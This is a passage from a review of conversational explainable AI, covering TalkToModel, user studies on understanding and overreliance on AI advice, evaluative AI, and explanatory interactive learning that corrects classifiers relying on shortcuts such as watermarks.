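1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language. "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".
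2. The program runs the command on the data and the model. If the user wants a feature attribution, it calculates four versions of LIME and one of SHAP. It then slightly alters the inputs that each one ranks highest, starting with the top input alone and continuing up to the top half. It normally keeps the attribution whose top-ranked inputs change the prediction most.
3. The program inserts the results into prewritten sentences. Slack and colleagues chose these over freely generated text so that the answers wouldn't contain invented information.

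The language includes commands that retrieve the previous group of people or the previous operation, so a user can ask a follow-up question such as "What do you predict for them?" without specifying the group again.

Errors can occur at every step. In the first step, TalkToModel blocks any command that breaks the rules of its language, but a valid command can still be the wrong one. On a German credit dataset, the best language model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of test questions. It got 74.6% right when its training data included the same combination of operations, and 44.6% when it didn't. This is a strict test. In the researchers' user study, the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 inputs. Current language models would probably make far fewer such mistakes.

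Better models don't remove ambiguity, though. If Ana asks, "What if my debt were 20% lower?", she might mean a fifth less debt, which would bring her ratio down to 24% and her score up to 39.8, and she would be refused. A program that subtracted 20 percentage points would use a ratio of 10%, get a score of 51 and approve her. TalkToModel's answers repeat the conditions it used, which gives an attentive user a chance to notice the mistake.

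In the second step, the best of five attributions may still be a poor one. The program also compares them using small changes to the original case, and another test of faithfulness might rank a different attribution first. In the third step, people can misread a correct number, such as Ana's share of −16. A language model could explain the number more flexibly than a fixed sentence, but it might also add reasons that don't come from the calculation.

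TalkToModel has no command for disputing a false record. If an applicant whose file wrongly lists missed payments says "I never missed a payment," the closest command would set her missed payments to zero, and the model would predict an approval. This would answer a hypothetical question but leave her file unchanged.

### Ana's conversation, move by move

A better program might handle the conversation like this. Most of the labels come from Madumal and colleagues' protocol. The test of understanding and the feedback come from Wachsmuth and Alshomary. Berman models correcting a false assumption and admitting that no answer is available.

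| | What happens | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program tells Ana that she scored 35 and needed 50, mainly because her file shows a missed payment. | Opening explanation |
| 2 | Ana asks why the bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment. | Follow-up question |
| 3 | The program replies that it doesn't. With an income of €3,900 and the same debt ratio, she would have got the loan despite the entry. | Correction of a false assumption |
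| 4 | Ana asks what would happen if her debt were 20% lower. | Follow-up question |
| 5 | The program asks whether she means a fifth less debt or a ratio of 10%. | Clarifying question |
| 6 | She means a fifth less, and the program tells her that she would score 39.8. | Further explanation |
| 7 | Ana objects that she has never missed a payment. | Challenge |
| 8 | The program confirms what the file shows and that she would score 55 without the entry. It can't tell whether the entry is true, so it sends her objection to someone who can check. | Further explanation, and admission that no answer is available |
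| 9 | The program asks what she expects to happen next. | Test of understanding |
| 10 | Ana expects to get the loan. The program explains that this depends on what the payment records show. | Feedback |

At step 8, the protocol would also have allowed the program to accept Ana's challenge or argue against it, but either reply would have been a guess. Without step 9, Ana might have thanked the program and left with a false expectation. TalkToModel's commands could supply the calculations up to step 6, but the system cannot refer a dispute to a person or test what a user has understood.

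### Tone, timing and history

The labels don't record how the program expresses itself. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that tone, timing, the system's persona and the history of the conversation are part of an explanation because they shape how people interpret it. In one of their scenarios, a health app advises a 72-year-old woman to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks what she said that was worrying, the app replies with blood-pressure averages and a medication score. The figures are accurate but confuse her, and she never mentions the problem to her doctor. In another, an AI tutor gives a student the same algebra explanation three times, although her repeated mistake suggests she needs a different one.

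These scenarios draw on earlier research, but they are illustrations, not measurements of the effect of tone or timing. Margaret's difficulty might be mostly with technical language, which better content would fix. Still, content and tone are often hard to separate. "You missed a payment" sounds like an accusation, and in Ana's case it is false. "Your file shows a missed payment" is more polite and more accurate, and it makes it easier for her to reply that the file is wrong.

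Conversational history can also make an explanation more convincing than it should be. In Mathur and Desai's third scenario, a travel assistant recommends a destination to David and explains that it remembered his child and his love of the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether these details influenced the recommendation or the assistant came up with the reason afterwards. Suppose Ana had mentioned that she is self-employed, and the program replied that it had taken her irregular income into account. She might feel heard, but the bank's formula has no input for employment, so this can't have affected her score. Anyone with access to the formula could catch the error, whereas David has nothing comparable to check.

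## Do people understand more and decide better when they can question the explainer?

Conversation clearly helps people find answers while the chatbot is open. The evidence is weaker, and some of it is negative, on what they still know after it closes, how well they feel they understand, and how good their decisions are. Researchers have measured these outcomes separately because a program could answer all of Ana's questions correctly without improving her understanding, or teach a loan officer a lot about the bank's formula without improving the officer's decisions.

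### Finding answers

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Participants used TalkToModel to answer five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicted diabetes, and a popular dashboard to answer five similar ones. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

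The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right, compared with 74.7% and 66.1% with the dashboard. This means they answered about 79% of all the questions correctly with TalkToModel and about 49% with the dashboard. The professionals got every question they answered with TalkToModel right, but only 62.5% of those they answered with the dashboard. The median time per question fell from 159 seconds with the dashboard to 76 with TalkToModel.

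Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, whereas with TalkToModel they could type the question. The study therefore shows that conversation makes explanations easier to find, but it can't show what participants learned about the model, because they had the tool in front of them throughout.

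Better language models make answers even easier to find. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, replaced the part of TalkToModel that interprets questions and writes replies with a single language model, and left the explanations themselves unchanged. Thirty lay people used both versions. They got 59.0% of answers right with the original and 92.1% with the new version, which also took about half as many turns per correct answer. The new language model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small by current standards.

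TalkToModel's score of 59.0% is much lower than in Slack and colleagues' study, although both studies used the diabetes data. Nguyen and colleagues included questions that took several turns to answer, and TalkToModel often failed to identify what a follow-up question referred to. In separate tests, 6% to 9% of the new version's replies were not fully supported by the explanation it had retrieved. TalkToModel largely avoids this risk because its sentences are prewritten.

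### What people know after the chatbot closes

Xuan and colleagues had 316 participants each study one kind of explanation of credit-limit decisions, either a SHAP attribution or curves showing how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied. Some participants saw only the explanation, some also used a full chatbot, and the rest used a version of the chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but didn't supply the missing information. All participants then took a test without the chatbot.

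Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attribution, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP attribution, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
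| Curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbot users also did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer. This suggests that they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their scores on those questions. For SHAP attributions, these scores rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full chatbot.

This is good evidence that a conversation can teach people something they retain for at least a few minutes. However, they learned how to read an explanation, and the test didn't measure how well they could predict the model's behaviour or make decisions with it. The experiment also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and in the researchers' earlier interviews, ordinary chat had often left misreadings uncorrected. The improvement therefore probably depended on how the chatbot replied, and can't be credited to just being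 able to ask questions. Extra time may also have helped, since the full-chatbot group took about 16 minutes and the explanation-only group about 10.

A language model might provide similar help if someone told it to check the user's understanding and adapt to it. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, with 277 participants and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Participants had up to 15 minutes to learn about the board game Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle. For some, the model's instructions told it only to act as an explainer, while for others they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use them. Everyone could ask questions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of questioning itself.

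| Average result | Plain instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how co-constructive the model was (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding before (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated understanding afterwards (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about applying the knowledge correct | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference between the two sets of instructions. Participants noticed that the model was involving them more, but on average they didn't understand the topic any better.

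Scores were more spread out with the longer instructions, with fewer people getting around 10 of the 14 comprehension questions right and more doing better or worse than that. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that co-construction helped some participants. If so, it must have held others back, because the averages were almost the same. They can't tell who gained, because they tested knowledge only after the conversation to avoid teaching participants anything through an earlier test.

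The average may be disappointing partly because the model asked more questions to check what participants knew, but didn't reliably act on the answers. In 14 conversations, a participant signalled that they hadn't understood something. In the model's next explanations, a standard index of text complexity fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. This is a very small sample, and simpler prose is only one way to help someone. A confused Quarto player might benefit more from an example position.

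Participants who did more of the explaining themselves tended to score slightly higher. This fits earlier findings that explaining something to yourself improves learning, but people who already understood the topic may also have found it easier to explain.

### Treating a chatbot as a partner

The explainer's instructions govern only its own side of the conversation. *Can AI explain AI?* (Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues, 2024) studied the users' side by recording 77 people in 29 sessions as they tried to work out an unfamiliar AI system. The system, Artemis, simulated cats learning over many generations to dodge falling hot dogs, and participants could change its settings with sliders. Next to it was Pythia, a GPT-4 chatbot with information about how Artemis worked. The researchers used *conversation analysis*, which examines talk, pauses and gestures in detail to see how people make sense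 of a situation together.

In one session, a woman wondered whether the AI was playing for the cats or the hot dogs. Her husband asked the chatbot, Pythia, who it wanted to win. Pythia replied that it had no preferences and that the aim was to watch the cats "controlled by an AI" improve. The woman read the part about the cats aloud and concluded that the AI played for them. That is a reasonable description of Artemis, but the couple didn't seem to distinguish Artemis from Pythia.

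Another pair had decided that the reset button locked in their settings, when it actually restored the defaults and restarted the simulation. In several sessions, people also wrongly concluded that they could train the cats with the mouse or the arrow keys. Pythia had access to the source code, but it only replied to messages, so it couldn't correct a belief that nobody had mentioned.

A third session went better. Pythia ended an explanation by asking whether the participants understood the role of mutation. They joked about whether they dared to say yes, then replied that maybe they did to some extent and asked Pythia to elaborate. The question worked because the participants treated it as deserving an honest answer.

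Klowait and colleagues conclude that a chatbot becomes an explainer only when people engage with it as a partner. They analyze three short excerpts in detail, so their analysis can show how this happens but not how often. Fichtel and colleagues' data weakly support this conclusion, since participants who were more motivated beforehand rated the model as more co-constructive.

### Better predictions, but not because of the chat

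In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured understanding and performance in the same experiment. Their 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from information such as temperature, wind speed and time of day. A model also made predictions, but the researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made noticeable errors, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds.

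All participants saw the model's predictions and charts of how each feature contributed to them. Some could also question a chatbot based on an OpenAI language model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers covering similar topics. Everyone practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each one. Then they predicted new cases for money, without feedback or help.

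| | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals) | 101 | 98 | 121 (the model) |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Participants clearly beat the model, with an average error of 99 rentals, but the differences between the two kinds of assistance were small and not significant. Every participant had both explanations and feedback, so beating the model isn't evidence that explanations help. The improvement could have come from the feedback alone, or from already knowing that few people cycle in very strong wind. The modest scores on where the model went wrong suggest that many participants corrected its predictions without being able to identify its weaknesses.

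Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but their figures don't rule out a substantial effect. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's effect on the average error that runs from about 10 rentals better to 15 worse, and the participants' advantage over the model was only 21 rentals. The chatbot may also have had little chance to help, because participants made only modest use of the assistance and the charts were fairly easy to read without it.

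### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can feel that they understand something when they don't. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people were confident they knew how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail, an effect called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar finding for AI by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

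People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understood it. Xuan and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their full chatbot greatly improved what people could correctly conclude from an explanation, but participants didn't rate the explanation as significantly easier to understand.

This also limits what some of the newest studies can establish. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model than those in the earlier experiments, to write explanations of XAI charts. But participants could not ask questions about the text, and the study measured only how well they felt they understood and how much they trusted what they saw.

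### Loan decisions with five interfaces

The illusion matters most when someone must decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. *Overreliance* is accepting the advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. For example, a loan officer would be overrelying on the system if they followed its recommendation to refuse Ana despite having seen proof that she never missed a payment.

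Researchers often measure how frequently people agree with an AI system or switch to its answer. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), neither measure shows whether people were right to do so. Frequent use of a chatbot doesn't show careful scrutiny either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Participants who relied too heavily on the chatbot kept going back to its responses throughout the task.

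He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, separated good reliance from bad in an experiment on loans. Their 306 participants judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using 11 pieces of information such as income and credit history. For each applicant, they first decided alone. Then they saw the AI system's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. Each participant used one of five interfaces:

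- **Advice only:** the recommendation without an explanation.
- **Dashboard:** five kinds of explanation, including SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details.
- **Scripted chatbot:** the same explanations, which participants reached by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- **Evaluative chatbot:** the scripted chatbot with prompts to compare the explanations with the participant's own reasons.
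- **Language-model chatbot:** a GPT-4 system that answered typed questions using the same explanations.

The researchers measured self-reliance by looking at cases in which the participant's first answer was right and the AI system's was wrong, and calculating how often the participant kept the right answer. Someone who kept it in one of two such cases would score 0.5. A matching measure looks at cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the system was right, and gives the share in which the participant switched.

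| Interface | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Agreed with the AI in the end | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Evaluative chatbot | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Language-model chatbot | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

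Every interface with explanations made people agree with the AI system more often. They tended to accept more of its good advice, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers. These effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between interfaces. Participants averaged 64.5% accuracy across all the interfaces and would have done better by copying every recommendation. The explanations evidently didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

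Self-reliance was significantly lower with the language-model chatbot than with the dashboard, but not with the scripted chatbot, so conversation alone doesn't seem to have reduced it. When participants using the language-model chatbot were right and the AI system was wrong, they kept their answer only about one time in nine. Each person's score depends on very few cases, because the system made only about three mistakes in ten, but the difference is large for groups of about 60 people.

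The paper's test did not support the hypothesis that the conversational interface would give users a better understanding of the AI system than the dashboard, although the abstract reports this benefit. Participants with the dashboard, the scripted chatbot and the evaluative chatbot did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the system. On the objective measure of understanding, the language-model group did significantly worse than all the other groups with explanations.

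That objective measure compares the three features participants named as most important to their own decisions with the features SHAP ranked highest for the AI system, so someone who understood the system perfectly but disagreed with it would score low. But disagreement probably doesn't explain the language-model group's result, because these participants ended up agreeing with the system 89% of the time. Many of them seem to have accepted its conclusions without adopting its reasons.

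He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which fluent answers make the AI system seem more capable than it is. They found that people who felt they understood the system, trusted it and found the explanations useful were also more likely to overrely on it. These are correlations, and the overreliance could have other causes. For example, the language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the advice-only group, so some participants may have been too tired to challenge the advice.

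Newer models would probably choose better explanations than GPT-4 did and describe them more accurately. But participants in the study by He and colleagues already had relevant explanations available, and the most fluent interface produced the most overreliance. A more capable model could increase overreliance by being more persuasive, or reduce it by pointing out when the advice is doubtful.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

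Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that explaining why it is right does little to help them examine the alternatives. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster, like most AI decision support, always says what you should do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer.

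Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which works like Prudence. The person chooses which options to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. He bases this on research suggesting that experts use intuition to narrow down the options and then look for evidence on each one that remains.

A less radical approach, called *cognitive forcing*, keeps the recommendation but makes people think first, for example by requiring a decision before they see it. According to Miller, experiments on this approach found slightly less overreliance but no significant improvement in performance, and participants liked these designs least. In the study by He and colleagues, participants also had to decide before they saw the advice, but they still gave up some correct answers afterwards.

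The evaluative chatbot in the study by He and colleagues was based on Miller's idea. It asked participants which three features had mattered most to their first decision and steered them towards explanations of those features. It did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the scripted chatbot. But participants still saw the AI system's recommendation, so the study wasn't a full test of Miller's proposal.

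In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) withheld the model's prediction from two of three groups. Participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The first group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without the prediction.

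The researchers calculated the *weight of evidence* that a feature x provides for a hypothesis h, such as "high price":

Weight of evidence = log [P(x given h) ÷ P(x given not h)]

In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of all other houses. Excellent construction is three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A feature that is less common among high-priced houses than among the others gets a negative weight, which counts against a high price.

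Participants who saw evidence for every price band made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups. They also overrelied on the model less than those who saw its prediction, but were slightly more likely to choose wrongly when it was right. This supports Miller's idea, although the prediction wasn't completely hidden. The three price bands were equally common in the data, so the model's prediction was the band with the highest total weight of evidence, which participants could have estimated by adding up the evidence they saw.

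The result didn't carry over to another task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no assistance. Others got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

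Their decisions differed in another way. Benk and Miller separated people's ability to tell real themes from false ones from their willingness to say that a theme was present. If H is the share of real themes that someone accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, then:

- Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

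Suppose one person accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones, and another accepts 93% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, but the first person's threshold is 0 and the second's is about −0.5. The second person needs less evidence to say yes, so they miss fewer real themes but accept more false ones.

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold compared with no assistance. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who worked without assistance. Knowing more about the subject improved sensitivity but did not prevent recommendations from lowering the threshold.

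Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because comparing accuracy would miss it. Whether it does harm depends on the task. Participants without assistance were very reluctant to accept a theme, so a lower threshold may have moved some participants closer to a sensible balance. In a forensic investigation, where a false match can lead to an innocent person being accused, the same shift could be dangerous.

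Exploring the evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions, where an accountable person has time to consider the options. A bank is unlikely to spend that time on every application, but it could when an applicant like Ana disputes a refusal.

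## What changes in a model when people correct its explanations?

Questioning an explanation doesn't change the model, even when the answers reveal something absurd, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Correcting wrong classifications often can't fix this kind of fault, because the classifier may put a post in the right category for a bad reason. In *explanatory interactive learning* (XIL), a person marks the bad reason, and a training procedure uses the mark to update the model.

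A model that relies on bad reasons can be dangerous. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) cite a model meant to decide which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, when asthma raises it. Patients with asthma had done better in the hospital data because they received better care. The model would have given them lower priority for the care that had protected them.

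### From word weights to neural networks

An early form of XIL let people edit the model directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders such as hockey and baseball. For each folder, it estimates how likely each word is to appear there, then combines these estimates for all the words in a message to predict its folder. Its explanation shows the words that affected the prediction, with the most influential in the largest type. Users can reduce a word's influence if it is too strong.

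Participants understood this system 52% better than a traditional one that learned only from relabelled messages, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Kulesza and colleagues also wanted every correction to be reversible, because users can make a model worse.

EluciDebug can offer this control because its model has a separate number for each word and folder. A neural network that classifies photos has no separate setting for a watermark that a person could turn down. Ross and colleagues found a way to train such a network to stop using inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, then put explanation and correction into a loop, which they named explanatory interactive learning. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*,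 combined the two approaches in one algorithm and tried it on images of diseased plants.

The loop works like this:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label, and a method such as LIME identifies the inputs behind the prediction.
3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, they supply the right one. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, they mark the inputs that should not have counted.
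4. The program retrains the model using the new labels and marks, then picks another example.

The marks identify what the model should ignore, but not what it should use instead. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny images that two different rules could classify equally well. Without marks, their network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the rule about the top row instead. Fifty marked images, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough if every batch of training data included them. On real data, though, a model might replace one bad rule with another, so one round of corrections may not be enough.

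### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. XIL can add a second part to it:

Total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability, and the explanation loss is high when the model's explanations conflict with the person's marks. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the explanation loss counts toward the total. At λ = 0, training ignores the marks.

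In the version by Ross and colleagues, the explanation loss is:

Explanation loss = sum over all examples n and inputs d of (A[n,d] × gradient[n,d])²

A[n,d] is 1 if the person marked input d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient measures how fast the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities for all possible labels changes when that input changes very slightly. Training therefore penalizes sensitivity to marked inputs. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding sensitivity to relevant inputs instead, but a confident model can rightly be insensitive to slight changes even in those, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

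λ is hard to choose. Researchers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading cue, a model that uses the cue will score highest. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the loss are roughly equal. If λ is far too high, the prediction loss has little effect on training, and the model does no better than guessing.

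### A watermark example

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photo shows a horse, using two features. *Shape* is +1 if software detects a horse-like outline and −1 if it doesn't. *Watermark* is +1 if the photo carries a certain photographer's mark and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier calculates:

Score = a × shape + b × watermark

The target score is +1 for horses and −1 for everything else, and any positive score counts as "horse". Shape gives the right answer in 80% of the training photos, but the watermark gives it in all of them because the photographer who uses it took all the horse photos and none of the others.

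A person marks the watermark as irrelevant. In a linear formula like this one, the gradient for each input is simply its weight, so the penalty is λ times the watermark's squared weight:

Total loss = average of (target − score)² + λ × b²

The weights that minimise this loss depend on λ:

| λ | Weight on shape (a) | Weight on watermark (b) | Accuracy on photos like the training ones | Accuracy when watermarks are random |
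|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.92 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 80% | 80% |
| 5.76 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 80% | 80% |

With no penalty, the classifier uses only the watermark. At λ = 0.64, the watermark's weight has halved and shape has gained some weight, so a feature attribution would look much better, but every decision stays the same. The classifier still rejects a clearly visible horse without a watermark, which scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Decisions change only once λ passes about 1.07, when shape outweighs the watermark.

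Accuracy on photos like the training ones then falls from 100% to 80% because the model no longer uses a cue that worked perfectly on those photos. The drop does not mean that the correction damaged the model.

Something similar happened with real photos. Schramowski and colleagues found that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the bottom left corner. After they trained it with corrections, its explanations no longer highlighted the tag, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss would be expected if the test photos carried the same tags, but we can't tell from these figures whether the classifier got better at recognising horses.

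Their plant experiment gives stronger evidence. A network distinguished healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones with 99% accuracy, using images taken at many wavelengths of light. That accuracy seemed too high for such a hard task, and the network was partly relying on the gel under the leaves. Training with corrections reduced the accuracy to 95%. The researchers then replaced the background with a uniform average, so that it could no longer help distinguish the leaves. With one choice of average, the original network scored 50% and the corrected one 82%. With another, the scores were 81% and 87%. The corrected network depended less on the background, although on ordinary colour images the researchers couldn't remove the dependence completely.

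### Changing the examples instead

Teso and Kersting used corrections to change the training data rather than the loss. For every input that the person marks as irrelevant, the program makes copies of the example with that input altered and the label unchanged. They call these copies *counterexamples*.

In the watermark case, the program could copy each training photo, add the watermark if it was missing or remove it if it was there, and keep the label. The watermark would then predict the label correctly only half the time. The weights with the lowest prediction loss would be 0.6 for shape and 0 for the watermark, with no λ to choose. The method also works for models that have no gradients. However, someone has to decide how to alter the input. Removing a watermark is easy, but removing a difference in lighting that affects the whole photo is much harder.

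In early tests, the two methods performed about equally well. Teso and Kersting added a small grey patch to photos of clothing. In the training photos, the patch's shade indicated the type of clothing, but in the test photos it was random. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test photos right. One counterexample per training photo raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. Ross and colleagues had used a similar patch on handwritten digits. The patch cut their network's test accuracy to 55%, and the penalty restored it to about 96%, the level the network reached on ordinary digits.

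These tests were favourable to XIL. The researchers had planted the patches themselves, so they could mark every misleading pixel and nothing else.

### Looking right without being right

The penalty applies to the explanation but is meant to change the model's behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether it does so. They pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained models to name the item. They also planted *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the test images, they assigned shortcuts at random.

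An outline of each item served as the human marking. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four ways of using it:

| Method | What the training does |
|---|---|
| Invariance (constrains the explanation) | Penalises any attribution outside the item |
| Alignment (constrains the explanation) | Rewards an attribution that matches the item's outline |
| Sufficiency (alters the inputs) | Adds images with everything except the item blanked out |
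| Uncertainty (alters the inputs) | Adds images without the item, on which the model should be unsure |

Constraining the explanation made it much more plausible, raising the share of the attribution that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Altering the inputs through sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less, and using uncertainty rarely helped.

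The researchers also showed the models images containing only the item or only the shortcut. Sufficiency most reliably made models better at using the item and worse at using the shortcut, which is direct evidence that it changed what the models relied on. Invariance and alignment produced smaller and less consistent changes.

Sufficiency did best with corner squares and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the item, because blanking out everything but the item removes both. Blanking can't remove a tint, which also covers the item. With tints, sufficiency had a smaller advantage over constraining the explanation, and neither approach gained much.

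One possible reason an explanation improves so much more than behaviour is that gradients describe only how the output responds to slight changes in the input. If a network's output hardly changes when a watermark fades by 1% but changes sharply when the watermark disappears, the gradient is close to zero. The penalty is then small and a gradient-based explanation looks fine, even though the network still depends on the watermark. This can't happen in the linear example, where the gradient is the same everywhere. Consistent with this, Dembinsky and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations, the kind they had trained on, improved more than LIME and SHAP explanations of the same models.

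The penalty may also have been too weak. The largest λ in the study was 1, and the invariance penalty was sometimes up to a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend making the two similar. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range of λ sufficient because the explanations had stopped improving within it, but in the watermark example the explanation improved well before any decision changed, so a stronger penalty might have changed behaviour more. On the other hand, constraining the explanation gained little even though the researchers chose each λ for its accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, which favours every method.

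Faithfulness tests didn't settle which models had improved. Dembinsky and colleagues changed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed early. Models trained with sufficiency often did worse on this test, even when they relied more on the item. An uncorrected model that depends on a corner square can do very well, because its explanation points to the square. A faithful explanation helps people find a bad reason, but checking whether a correction worked requires removing the shortcut and seeing what the model does.

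### How well do people correct?

In most of these experiments, the corrections came from the researchers' knowledge of where they had put the shortcut, not from people marking errors. Real people make mistakes, and the order in which they see a model's errors might influence them. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe an earlier study in which people who saw a system succeed first came to rely on it too much, while those who saw it fail first underestimated it. But participants in that study couldn't correct the system.

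Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photos in which a box supposedly showed where a classifier had detected a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photos. For one group, the share of the classifier's boxes that were correct rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. On average, participants' boxes covered about three-quarters of the true face area in all three groups. Order had its clearest effect on difficult photos where the classifier's box was wrong. On these, people who had seen most of the errors early were slightly less inclined to go along with the bad explanation. Their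 final boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

The second experiment split the task into two sessions, with a supposed update in between. The first session differed between groups, but the second was the same for all 354 participants. The first session had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the classifier in the second, and only a tiny effect on their accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

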